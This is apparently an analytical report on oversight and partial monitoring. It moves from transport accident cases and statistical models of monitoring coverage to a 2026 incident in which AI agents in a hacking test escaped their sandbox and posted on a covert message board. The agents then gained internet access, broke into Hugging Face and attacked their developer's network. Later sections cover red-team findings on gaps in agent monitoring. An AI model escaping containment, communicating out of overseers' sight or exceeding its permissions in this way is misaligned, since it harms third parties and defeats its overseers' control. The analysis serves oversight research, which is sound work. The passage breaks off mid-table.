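Until a few months earlier, Uber would have had two people in the car. The company said it removed the second because that person mainly took notes on the car's behaviour, and engineers could get the same information from its logs afterwards. The logs may have replaced the notes, but the second person could also have told the operator to look at the road. The car had a camera facing the operator, but the NTSB found that Uber rarely checked the recordings to see whether operators were following its rules.

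The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own braking system on, varying how Herzberg might have moved. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 simulations and slowed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in a good result, but the simulations give at least a rough idea of what Uber lost by disabling the system. After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's braking on during automated driving, so engineers could solve the interference problem.

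Neither account of drift fits the Tempe case very well. Uber's engineers switched off working emergency braking as part of the design and named the operator as the substitute, rather than losing the braking through many small shortcuts or loosening a standard after a long series of safe departures. The company then weakened the substitute by halving the crew, without restoring the braking.

### Washington, 2025

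On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board both aircraft. It was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

One controller was working two positions in the control tower, one for helicopters and another, called local control, for aircraft landing and taking off. According to the NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the controller told the helicopter crew about the airliner a little under two minutes before the collision. The airliner was then 6.5 nautical miles away, and its lights were among those of several other aircraft. The helicopter's instructor pilot reported it in sight and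 asked for visual separation, which means keeping clear of it by eye, and the controller agreed.

The instructor pilot had not positively identified the airliner. Poor radio reception had kept the helicopter crew from learning that it was circling to a different runway, so they did not expect it to cross their path. Twenty seconds before impact, the controller told them to pass behind it, but one of the pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds during the message and blocked that instruction.

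The controller never gave the airliner's crew the traffic advisory that the NTSB considers was required. Neither crew received a safety alert, although issuing such alerts is a first-priority duty. The NTSB found that the workload of the combined positions led to duties being prioritised wrongly, and that the tower had no structured way to assess risks as they built up. People can follow a rule about which duties to drop first only if they have enough attention left to apply it.

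The NTSB recommended that the FAA require supervisors to write down why they combine any position with local control. This would make the decision more like a waiver. It also recommended limits on how long supervisors can work at a stretch.

The airport's traffic put pressure on the tower. The NTSB called the arrival rate unsustainable and found that airlines' schedules regularly strained the staff. Visual separation helped keep traffic moving because controllers could rely on pilots to avoid each other. Over time it became the main way of keeping helicopters and airliners apart, a change the NTSB calls "gradual normalization". Demand for efficiency made visual separation attractive, as Rasmussen would expect, and Vaughan's cycle could explain why people kept trusting it after so many flights had ended safely.

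Onboard equipment did little to fill the gap. The airliner's collision avoidance system worked as designed, but below a certain altitude it does not tell pilots how to manoeuvre. In the NTSB's simulations, a newer system with a lower altitude limit reduced the risk of collision by more than 90%. The helicopter crew had tablets that could have warned them 48 seconds before impact, but Army pilots did not usually watch the tablets while flying low on these routes, and their helmets could not play the tablets' audio.

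The helicopter also had a transponder that could broadcast its position. It was switched on but broadcast nothing because its settings had been wrong since installation. The NTSB concluded that this made no difference to what the airliner's crew or the controller knew that night. Still, a pilot could check this safety layer and wrongly believe it was working.

### Years of data without oversight

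The FAA had ample data about the danger. The NTSB reviewed five programmes for reporting safety incidents, the Army's own reports, and three sources of data on aircraft positions. It found that the risk of a midair collision was apparent in several data sources and that air traffic staff had repeatedly raised concerns. The Army had evidence that its helicopters regularly flew above the maximum altitude for their routes. The helicopter that crashed was also flying too high, partly because the Army had not adequately informed pilots about the permitted errors in their altimeters.

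The FAA had placed the helicopter route close to one runway's approach path. It was supposed to review the route regularly but did not. One explanation is that the evidence was scattered. The NTSB found that the FAA, the Army and the industry did not share or analyse their data effectively, so people were less likely to notice recurring close encounters. The Army's safety management system was also incomplete and could not capture the risk.

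Scattered data cannot be the whole explanation, because the NTSB also found that FAA managers knew of risks that should have led to changes. The FAA could have changed the route before the fatal accident. It restricted the airspace immediately afterwards, and on 14 March 2025, about six weeks after the accident, it removed the relevant section of the route from its charts.

A close encounter between two aircraft is also ambiguous evidence, because a manager can take it as a warning that they nearly collided or as proof that the pilots saw each other and the system worked. If nobody has to decide between these interpretations, the second is more convenient because it requires no change to the route or schedule. More recorded encounters may even strengthen that interpretation, since each one ended safely.

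An AI company could make the same mistake with its logs. Suppose they show an agent trying to delete customer records once a week, and a developer happens to stop it each time. After a year, the company might conclude that its developers are reliable. To use the logs for oversight, it would need to set a threshold in advance, such as three attempts in a month, and give someone the authority to restrict the agent when the count reaches it.

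### What accident reports can't show

People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which is called hindsight bias. An investigator starts with a crash and works backwards, so every missing safety layer looks like a step towards it. The people who made the decisions saw a faulty horn on one train, a quiet night, or two braking systems that might interfere with each other. Most decisions to run without a safety layer probably never lead to harm.

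Written warnings from before the accident partly protect against this bias. Washington is the strongest of the four cases in this respect, because air traffic staff raised their concerns beforehand. But a large aviation authority receives warnings about many places. To judge whether the FAA was unusually careless about this route, one would need to know how many equally serious warnings it had about others, and how many of those were not followed by an accident.

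Accident reports also give little evidence of how often organisations switch off a safety layer, because investigators mostly study the occasions that ended badly. Suppose a railway runs a million journeys a year and has two crashes, one of them on a train whose warning system was off. The crash reports would look the same whether the system was off on 1% of journeys or on half of them. If it was off on 1%, a crash was about a hundred times more likely without it, but if it was off on half, the crashes give no sign that it made any difference.

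The cases are better evidence of how a safety layer can lapse than of how often this happens. Southall shows that a company can run a train with two protective systems off, and Tempe shows that engineers can deliberately disable a working one. In both cases there is also a plausible physical reason why the missing layer mattered, which does not depend on how common such lapses are.

These cases are weaker evidence for Rasmussen's or Vaughan's accounts of drift, because almost any series of past decisions can look like drift if it ends in an accident. A fairer test would follow organisations under similar pressure from the start, including those that kept their defences and those that dropped some without harm. Berman's notes on 60 ordinary flights come closer, because he chose the flights without knowing how they would end. A company could collect similar evidence about itself by recording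 every hour that a monitor is off, why it is off and who agreed to it, even when nothing goes wrong.

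## How much oversight does partial monitoring give?

If a company recorded every hour that its monitor was off, it could calculate its coverage, but not what share of dangerous events happened in those hours. Coverage of 84% can leave nearly half of the dangerous events unexamined if the monitor tends to be off when the work is riskiest.

### From coverage to hazards covered

Let c be the chance that a company monitors a given task, and h the chance that the task is dangerous. Both vary by task. E[ ] denotes the expectation, or average over all tasks, so E[c] is the coverage and E[h] is the average chance that a task is dangerous.

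For a single task, the chance that it is dangerous and that the company monitors it is c times h. The average of this over all tasks is E[ch], and dividing by the average danger gives the share of hazards covered:

share of hazards covered = E[ch] / E[h]

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together. It is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

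Cov(c,h) = E[ch] − E[c] × E[h]

The covariance is positive if the company monitors dangerous tasks more than safe ones, negative if it monitors them less, and zero if monitoring is unrelated to danger. Rearranging the definition gives E[ch] = E[c] × E[h] + Cov(c,h), and dividing both sides by E[h] gives

share of hazards covered = E[c] + Cov(c,h) / E[h]

The share of hazards covered equals the coverage plus a correction, which is the covariance between monitoring and hazard divided by the hazard rate, E[h]. Because hazards are rare, E[h] is very small, so the correction can be large even when the covariance is tiny.

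In an invented example, the online shop's agent carries out a million tasks, 80% of them in quiet periods and 20% in busy ones. In quiet periods, 1 task in 10,000 is dangerous, and the developers monitor 95% of tasks, including 76 of the 80 dangerous ones. In busy periods, 10 tasks in 10,000 are dangerous, and the developers monitor 40%, including 80 of the 200 dangerous ones. Coverage is 84%, but the developers monitor only 156 of the 280 dangerous tasks, or about 56%. In the formula, the covariance is −0.0000792 and E[h] is 0.00028, so the correction takes about 28 percentage points off the coverage.

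The calculation assumes that, within each period, the developers are equally likely to monitor dangerous and safe tasks. If they also skip the riskiest tasks in busy periods, the true share is even lower.

An analyst could easily overlook the problem, because the correlation between monitoring and danger in this example is only about −0.013. The shop's own records would also understate the hazard rate. They show 1.9 hazards per 10,000 monitored tasks, but the rate per 10,000 is 2.8 across all tasks and 7.8 among unmonitored tasks.

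The same identity applies to surveys. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows that the error in a survey's average equals the covariance between answering and the quantity of interest, divided by the share of people who answered. This holds exactly, however people came to respond. Meng applied it to a survey on the 2016 US presidential election and estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between reporting a vote and supporting Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people would estimate Trump's share of the vote no better than answers from about 400 people chosen at random.

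### Missing readings on polluted days

In US air pollution monitoring, coverage was lower when danger was higher. State and local governments measure their own air quality to show that they meet federal standards, and each monitor is typically allowed to miss up to 25% of its scheduled readings in a quarter. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) compared the timing of missed readings with the days on which local governments issued pollution alerts.

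Mu and colleagues began with a monitor on the roof of a firehouse in Jersey City, which produced 88% of its scheduled readings on average. This share fell by 28 percentage points on the days of 21 pollution alerts between 2007 and 2014. They then tested 1,359 monitors across the country and found clusters of them with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. They estimated that fine particle levels were above the limit for the annual average on 23% of the days when the suspicious monitors had missing readings.

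Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suggested that local agencies may have an innocent reason for taking monitors offline, such as doing maintenance to prepare for an expected pollution episode. The reason affects whether anyone cheated, but polluted days are missing from the record either way. Federal regulators ignored the missing days, which amounts to assuming that the covariance between monitoring and pollution is zero.

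### When discretion beats uniform checking

Choosing which tasks to monitor can also work better than checking all tasks uniformly. In the table, the shop's tasks and hazards stay the same, and only the developers' choice of which tasks to monitor changes.

| How the developers choose | Quiet tasks monitored | Busy tasks monitored | Coverage | Hazards covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They check less when busy | 95% | 40% | 84% | 56% |
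| They check all periods equally | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| They check every busy task first | 80% | 100% | 84% | 94% |
| They check less overall, but mostly busy tasks | 40% | 95% | 51% | 79% |

For a given number of checks, discretion beats uniform checking exactly when the covariance is positive. If discretion also leads people to check less, it is better only when the gain from choosing well outweighs the lost coverage. In the last row, the developers monitor barely half of the tasks, but a uniform rule would have to cover more than 79% of them to do better.

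For partial monitoring to provide good oversight, the people doing it must know where the danger is, be able to check there, and have a reason to look. Air traffic controllers know when the sky is dangerous, but may be too busy then to issue traffic advisories. The agencies that ran air pollution monitors often produced the pollution forecasts too, so they knew which days mattered most. But a bad reading could bring expensive regulation, which gave them a reason not to look on those days.

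Agencies like the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator of workplace safety, can inspect only a tiny proportion of the sites they are responsible for (The Regulatory Review, *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, 2024). In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) found that inspecting a randomly chosen workplace led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries there on average over the next five years, a fall of 9%. They estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries if it had used machine learning to find the workplaces where an inspection would help most.

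This supports using a statistical model to target inspections, not leaving the choice to inspectors. The random inspections also provided the evidence on what inspections achieve. If inspectors had gone only where they expected trouble, it would have been much harder to separate the effect of a visit from the reasons for it.

### What random samples can catch

A company that doesn't know which tasks are dangerous, or doesn't trust its staff to monitor them, can pick tasks to monitor at random. The covariance between a task's danger and whether it is monitored is then zero on average.

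Let s be the share of tasks the company samples, and d the chance that a reviewer who sees a bad event recognises it. The company catches any one bad event with probability sd and misses it with probability 1 − sd. If n events are independent, it misses all of them with probability (1 − sd) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − sd)^n

With a perfect reviewer (d = 1) and a sampling rate of 0.2%, the chance of catching at least one of ten bad events is only about 2%. The chance of catching at least one reaches 50% at about 347 bad events, or at 14 if the sampling rate is 5%.

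Published work on audits uses the same reasoning. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, calculate that an auditor who samples 10% of a dataset has a more than 99% chance of selecting at least one bad item if there are fifty, but only a 10% chance if there is one. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose that auditors question AI developers' staff to check whether they understand the work that AI did for them. If staff would fail on 5% of projects, auditors need 14 random audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure, 45 for a 90% chance and 90 for a 99% chance.

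With a 5% sample and 14 bad events, the shop would catch an average of 0.7 events and miss 13.3. A random sample can reveal a recurring problem, which the company can then fix, but it is a poor defence against an event that must not happen even once.

Random samples are better for measuring danger. A random 5% of all the shop's tasks would typically give a hazard rate within about 0.7 per 10,000 of the truth, while the rate in the developers' much larger set of monitored tasks is off by 0.9 per 10,000. The shop could also keep its existing monitoring and sample 5% of the tasks that the developers had skipped. It should find about six hazards in that sample of 8,000 tasks, compared with the one or two it would expect from the rate in its records.

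Bodkin and colleagues recommend a similar mixture. Auditors would have considerable discretion over what to examine, because warning signs are important when failures are rare, but would choose some projects at random to track trends.

### Imperfect reviewers and small samples

Reviewers also miss some violations. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) calculates how many transcripts of AI agents' work a reviewer must find clean to rule out, with 95% confidence, a violation rate of 5% or more. A perfect reviewer needs about 59, while one who misses half the violations needs about 119.

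An automated reviewer can realistically miss about half of violations. In the paper's tests, two AI models searched 298 transcripts for signs that an agent had access to the answers. Human graders had found more than a potential violation in 32 of them. One model caught 15 of these and the other caught 17.

Adding a second reviewer helped less than it would have if the two models' mistakes had been unrelated. Twelve of the 32 violations got past both models, instead of the expected eight or so. Some violations were probably hard for either model to recognise, and repeated checks add little in such cases.

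A small sample with no failures is also weak evidence that a system is safe. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports how often AI agents did damage in repeated attempts at business tasks, such as correcting the price in a contract. On many tasks, the agents did no damage in eight attempts, but the true damage rate could still be as high as 37%, at the 95% confidence level. On another task, they did damage in 4 of 32 attempts. At that rate, a company that tried the task eight times would see no damage about a third of the time.

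### Linked events and repeated draws

The sampling formula also fails when bad events are linked. Suppose the shop samples 5% of its agent's working sessions and reads each one in full. If ten bad events occur in ten separate sessions, the shop has a 40% chance of catching at least one. If all ten occur in the same session, the chance is only 5%, though a reviewer who opened that session could find all of them.

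The sample must also be truly random. Karamuk and colleagues consider a data holder with 1,000 items, ten of them bad, who must disclose a random 10%. With one draw, the holder escapes detection 35% of the time. If the holder can secretly draw five samples and show only the best, this rises to 88%. They propose that the holder commit to the data before an outside source of random numbers selects the sample. Even then, an auditor learns nothing about items the holder left out of the committed data.

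### Behaviour that changes when nobody is watching

Both formulas hold danger constant, but people may behave differently when they know nobody is checking. The EPA lets many sites measure particle pollution only one day in six and publishes the dates in advance. Zou (2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 in *Unwatched Pollution* to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days. Pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, and the gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent pollution was close to the legal limit. Zou found no gap at sites monitored daily. One day in six would be a generous sample if the dates were secret, but with the dates published, the readings understated pollution on the other five days.

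Inspection games, a branch of game theory, cover partial monitoring. They grew out of work on arms control in the 1960s, and their uses now include auditing and environmental surveillance (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002, *Inspection games*). *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods to inspect, facing an opponent who can count the inspections she makes. Her best plan is to decide at random in each period whether to inspect, with probabilities that depend on how many periods and inspections remain.

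For example, suppose an inspector can make one visit in two weeks, and a violator would lose as much by being caught as he would gain by succeeding. By von Stengel's formula, she should visit in the first week with probability one third and otherwise in the second. Tossing a fair coin would be worse, because the violator could wait to see whether she came in the first week. Half the time she would, and he could then safely break the rules in the second.

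If the inspector can commit openly to the best random inspection plan, the inspected party obeys the rules until the last inspection, after which nothing deters a violation. An AI agent that could tell when its monitor was off would be in the same position, so a company would do better to keep some chance of a check at all times.

### Catching a hazard in time

A monitored hazard can still cause harm if nobody recognises it or acts soon enough. Suppose the shop's monitor recognises 80% of the hazards it examines, and the developers receive half of those alerts in time to stop the release. If these rates are the same in quiet and busy periods, the developers stop only about 22% of hazards, although their coverage is 84%.

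In von Stengel's model, a violator keeps the gains from earlier violations even if the inspector catches him later. Von Stengel gives one example of a series of thefts of nuclear material, the last of which provides enough for a bomb. An inspector who discovers the thefts after that is too late to prevent the danger that the inspections were for.

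## What happened where AI companies chose which work to monitor?

On 19 July 2026 a security alert led OpenAI staff to AI agents that had taken control of part of the company's research network during a series of cybersecurity tests. About a week earlier, agents in the same series had caused a worse incident by breaking into Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been monitoring many of its training runs and most of the agents that wrote code for its staff, but not these tests.

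### How the agents got out

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to exploit a weakness in software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company runs such tests to learn what a model can do and which safeguards it needs. Each agent worked in a sandbox with no direct access to the internet. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a package service it hosted that could reach the internet.

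OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident on 21 July and promised a technical report, which it published on 26 August. The dates in the table come from that report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes the first stray file to Artifactory. |
| 12–13 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Others find such notes and add their own, which creates a message board. |
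| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices message board activity and disallowed internet access. |
| 26–27 June | Agents taking ExploitGym gain administrator access to Artifactory. A security tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity makes Artifactory unavailable. Staff discover the intrusion, rebuild the service and resume the tests. |
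| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board. |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed online and shares them. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which discloses the attack on 16 July. |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network leads staff to the agents. |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, informs Hugging Face and makes its involvement public. |

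At Hugging Face, the agents ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. A smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells with more safeguards.

The alert on 19 July came from a tool that monitors OpenAI's own systems, and it concerned the agents' separate attack on those systems, not the break-in at Hugging Face. On 17 July, after reading about the break-in, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's network, OpenAI might have learned of its role from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

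OpenAI had records of what the agents were doing. Its technical report dates the first stray file to 07:59 on 20 April, 90 days before the alert. Investigators used the logs to reconstruct the attack almost minute by minute, but no monitor read the agents' chains of thought in these tests in time to stop them.

### Warnings before the break-in

The team that noticed the message board in late May had seen agents communicating without permission and getting onto the internet, two of the main elements of the July attack. But when staff dealt with the Artifactory outage on 5 July, the leaders responsible did not know that the message board existed or why the agents' messages mattered. OpenAI accepts that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

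The staff who responded on 27 June knew more. A security tool had detected a port sweep, in which someone probes a network for open connections. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into other parts of the network. On-call staff still advised that the run could continue. Agents taking a hacking test are supposed to probe software, so the staff may have thought the alert was a side effect of the test. Two weeks later, agents taking the same test broke into Hugging Face.

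Staff responded more forcefully on 5 July, but they treated the problem as a flaw in Artifactory. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Rebuilding the service also happened to wipe the message board. The tests resumed on 7 July. The repair had closed one way out, but the agents were still looking for others, and by 8 July they were back on the internet.

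Press accounts emphasise different failures. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes OpenAI's monitoring as inadequate because it failed to alert the researchers running the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on warnings the company missed or failed to act on. If those missed warnings were the main problem, more monitoring might only have sent more alerts to people who had not acted on earlier ones.

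Poor escalation better explains why OpenAI was still running the tests in July, since people inside the company had seen the agents' behaviour in May and again in June. Missing coverage better explains why the company noticed nothing while its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

Better coverage might also have improved escalation. The responders in June saw a port sweep and some odd files, which could pass for part of a hacking test. The agents' chains of thought were much more explicit. One agent called its own attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized", and another declined to join what it called "clearly infrastructure hacking". A manager who had read those lines would have found it harder to let the test continue.

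### OpenAI's estimate of what monitoring would have caught

In August OpenAI estimated that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have detected the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If the breach is dated to 11 July, the alert would have come by about 10 July.

A monitor would plausibly have noticed something, because the agents wrote openly about their plans. OpenAI also ran some of the agents' work through the model that reviews risky actions in its coding product. In these preliminary tests, the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI tested.

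The lead time of more than a day is less certain. The estimate is for the monitors OpenAI was using in August, after expanding them, not the ones it had in early July. While investigating the incident, OpenAI also used hindsight to make its monitor better at recognising the kinds of behaviour involved. If the August system includes those improvements, its success on the July incident is weak evidence of how it would do on an unfamiliar one. OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble this one.

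The estimate also doesn't include a false alarm rate. A monitor that raised an alert about every hacking test would have caught this one, but staff would soon have stopped taking its alerts seriously. Staff might also have let the test continue, as they did after the 27 June alert.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on six days they spent at OpenAI as outside investigators. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They concentrated on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, so the account of May and June still comes mainly from OpenAI.

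When OpenAI reviewed its past training runs, it found that during one that contributed to the research model, agents had increasingly shared data with each other without permission and probed systems outside their tasks. OpenAI had monitors on many of its training runs at the time. If this run was among them, the monitors missed the trend or nobody acted on it. Otherwise, the gap in coverage extended beyond the cybersecurity tests.

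### The riskiest work had the least monitoring

ExploitGym was a particularly risky activity to leave unmonitored. The agents' task was to hack, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the agents' full ability. The agents also lacked the instructions that steer OpenAI's models when customers use them. OpenAI later found that models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software.

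Some of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents rarely gave up, and the longer they could work on a problem, the more likely they were to look for a way out of the sandbox.

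OpenAI could have used its own test results to list the unsolved tasks in advance. Monitoring only the attempts at those 198 tasks would have covered nearly all the tasks that came up on the board. Few people would have thought of this in June, when it was less obvious that an impossible task could end in an attack on another company. Still, a company that can't monitor everything could start with the tasks its models keep failing, especially when it has given them the tools to hack.

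Most of OpenAI's monitoring went to coding, and these tests had none. Monitoring was therefore probably lower where the danger was higher, and a high monitoring figure for coding would overstate the share of hazards covered.

Reviewing even a small random sample of the tests would have been much better than reviewing none, because many agents were using the message board. If 300 runs had mentioned it (an invented figure), a reviewer who read a random 1% of all runs would have had a 95% chance of opening at least one of them, and one who read 0.2% would have had a 45% chance. Leaving out the whole category reduced the chance to zero. The reviewer would also have needed to read the sample within days, because the break-in came only three days after the first new messages on 8 July.

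### Why OpenAI left the tests unmonitored

OpenAI believed that the tests were isolated. It had tested the sandbox, and it describes its network rules as a balance between security and usefulness, based on how it understood the threat at the time. A company that trusts its sandbox has little reason to monitor the work inside it. Srikumar and Nguyen's objection to relying on sandboxes alone applies here, because the agents escaped through vulnerabilities that OpenAI had not known about. The agents built the first message board without exploiting a vulnerability, because OpenAI had given them shared credentials that let them write files to Artifactory.

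OpenAI says that its monitoring had focused on the use of its most advanced models for coding, rather than on research work such as training and testing. Coding was a sensible place to start, since coding agents work on software that the company depends on. But its research agents were becoming more capable too, and OpenAI did not extend the monitoring to all of them until after the incident.

The need to measure a model's full ability justifies switching off some safeguards, but not going without a monitor. A filter that refuses hacking requests would spoil a hacking test, whereas a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and alerts a person changes the result only if that person has to step in. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for tests in which its stronger models use tools, so it evidently thinks a monitored test can still measure full ability.

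The computing power needed for monitoring probably mattered as well, though OpenAI does not give it as a reason. The company says it is now using significantly more computing power for chain-of-thought monitoring, which suggests that full coverage requires a lot of it. A test like ExploitGym would take a lot of computing power to monitor because the agents reason at great length, but the longest runs were also the most likely to involve the message board.

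OpenAI did not give false alarms or privacy, two other common objections to monitoring, among its explanations. False alarms could be a real problem in hacking tests, where much of the permitted behaviour looks like an attack. Privacy would be a weak objection here, because the ExploitGym agents were working on test problems and had no human user whose conversations might be read.

### Stated and measured coverage

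In March 2026 OpenAI reported that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. Its monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, could read everything a coding agent had seen and done, as well as the agent's chain of thought. The unmonitored 0.1% came mainly from unusual setups and agents running on employees' own machines.

People outside the company had few ways to check such figures. On 26 June, the day agents gained administrator access to Artifactory, METR (2026) published a summary of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR cited OpenAI's "extensive monitoring of internal deployments", which had revealed relevant incidents. It also warned that an ordinary pre-release evaluation could not establish whether models were learning to evade the monitoring, because that would require deep access to the company's systems.

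METR soon got that access. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an exercise at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Rein and Kaufman, one from METR and the other from Redwood Research, wanted to estimate how much of its agents' activity OpenAI monitored, and to find out whether agents could in principle disable or undermine the monitoring. They could read OpenAI's code, internal documents and instructions to its monitors, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

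*Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that an estimated 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring. For agents that reached OpenAI's models through the Responses API, an interface for other software, the estimate was roughly 75% to 94%. This second estimate included only models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, and METR described it as substantially uncertain in both directions. CNA reported the same range.

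OpenAI's March figure of 99.9% was a share of coding traffic, while the 75% estimate was a share of agents' traffic through a particular interface, whatever the agents were doing. The lower estimate therefore doesn't show that the March figure was false. For example, if a company's agents carry out 1,000 coding tasks and 500 research tasks, and it monitors 999 of the coding tasks and 250 of the research tasks, it can truthfully report 99.9% coverage of coding even though it monitors only 83% of all tasks.

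The Codex figure of 99.2% is the closest match to OpenAI's claim of 99.9%, but the unmonitored share is eight times as high, at 0.8% rather than 0.1%. Part of the gap may reflect changes between March and July, or differences in what counts as coding traffic.

The estimates are also for traffic that was eligible for monitoring, whether or not a monitor examined it. Actual coverage could have been lower, because a system can fail to monitor an agent it was set up to cover. One of the vulnerabilities Rein and Kaufman found could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored.

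With coverage somewhere between 75% and 94%, OpenAI could have left as little as 6% of this traffic unmonitored or as much as 25%, about four times more. Two researchers with access to the code and the engineers could not narrow the range further in three weeks. A company that wants to know its own coverage probably has to count its agents' activity as it happens, because coverage is hard to work out afterwards.

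Neither percentage measures the share of hazards covered. The monitors did not run at all on the tests that led to the break-in. An executive who saw only the 99.9% figure in the spring could easily have thought the company was monitoring nearly everything its agents did.

### What outsiders could check

OpenAI received a 61-page report on the exercise, but the public got only a summary. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad account and had given OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information. The two researchers worked under escort, on devices that never left OpenAI's premises. OpenAI has told the evaluators that it has since fixed all the vulnerabilities in the safeguards it uses in practice, but they have not verified this.

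An AI company could publish how much of each kind of work it monitors, and how it measured this, without explaining how to evade the monitors. It has good reasons to keep some other details private. A full description of the weak points could help someone exploit them, and AI companies worry that visiting evaluators might take trade secrets to competitors.

The redaction rules were stricter than in some of METR's earlier work. In their August investigation, Wijk and colleagues could state that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from what they noted in the text. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, contains a similar assurance. For the October summary, the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, so readers have less basis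 for judging whether the missing material would change their view.

The results are also out of date. Rein and Kaufman examined the monitoring as it stood on 21 July and earlier, while OpenAI was already expanding it. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) quotes METR's caution that the exercise did not establish "the expanded system's current coverage". The range of 75% to 94% is therefore evidence about OpenAI's monitoring around the time of the incident, and its coverage may have become much better since then.

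Anthropic has also let METR examine its monitoring. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks testing some of the company's internal systems for monitoring and securing agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. METR later reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings and on automated research. The March test shows that Anthropic's systems, like OpenAI's, had weaknesses that an outsider could find within weeks. But a test of some of Anthropic's systems can't establish what share of its agents' work the company monitors, or whether that share includes the riskiest work.

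## Can people keep up with reviewing what AI systems do?

A company that monitored all of its AI agents' work would still need people to judge what the monitors found and to approve the most important changes. Requiring this review doesn't give reviewers more time, so the quality of the review can still depend on how much they have to read.

### When changes arrive faster than people can read them

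Suppose the online shop's software blocks every change its agents make until a developer approves it. One developer reviews all the changes and needs 12 minutes to read each one carefully, so she can handle five an hour. If the agents submit six an hour, the backlog grows by one every hour. After a 40-hour week, 40 changes are waiting, and a new one will wait eight hours. To keep up, she would have to review each change in ten minutes, or in five if the agents' output doubled to 12 an hour.

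Delays begin before she reaches her limit, because changes arrive unevenly. In the simplest model in queueing theory, a single reviewer can handle μ changes an hour on average, and λ changes an hour arrive at random moments. If review times also vary randomly (following an exponential distribution) and λ is smaller than μ, the average time from submission to approval is

1 / (μ − λ) hours

With μ = 5, this is one hour if four changes arrive per hour, two hours at 4.5 and ten hours at 4.9. If five or more arrive per hour, the backlog has no stable average and tends to keep growing.

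The shop could hire more reviewers, slow down the agents, or let some changes through without human review. Otherwise the developer has to either fall behind or rush her reviews. Her manager can see a backlog but probably has no record of how carefully she read each change, so she is likely to rush, and she can comply with the rule even if she approves a change after 12 seconds.

### A company that doubled its output

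In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It counted pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before someone merges them into the shared code.

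| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
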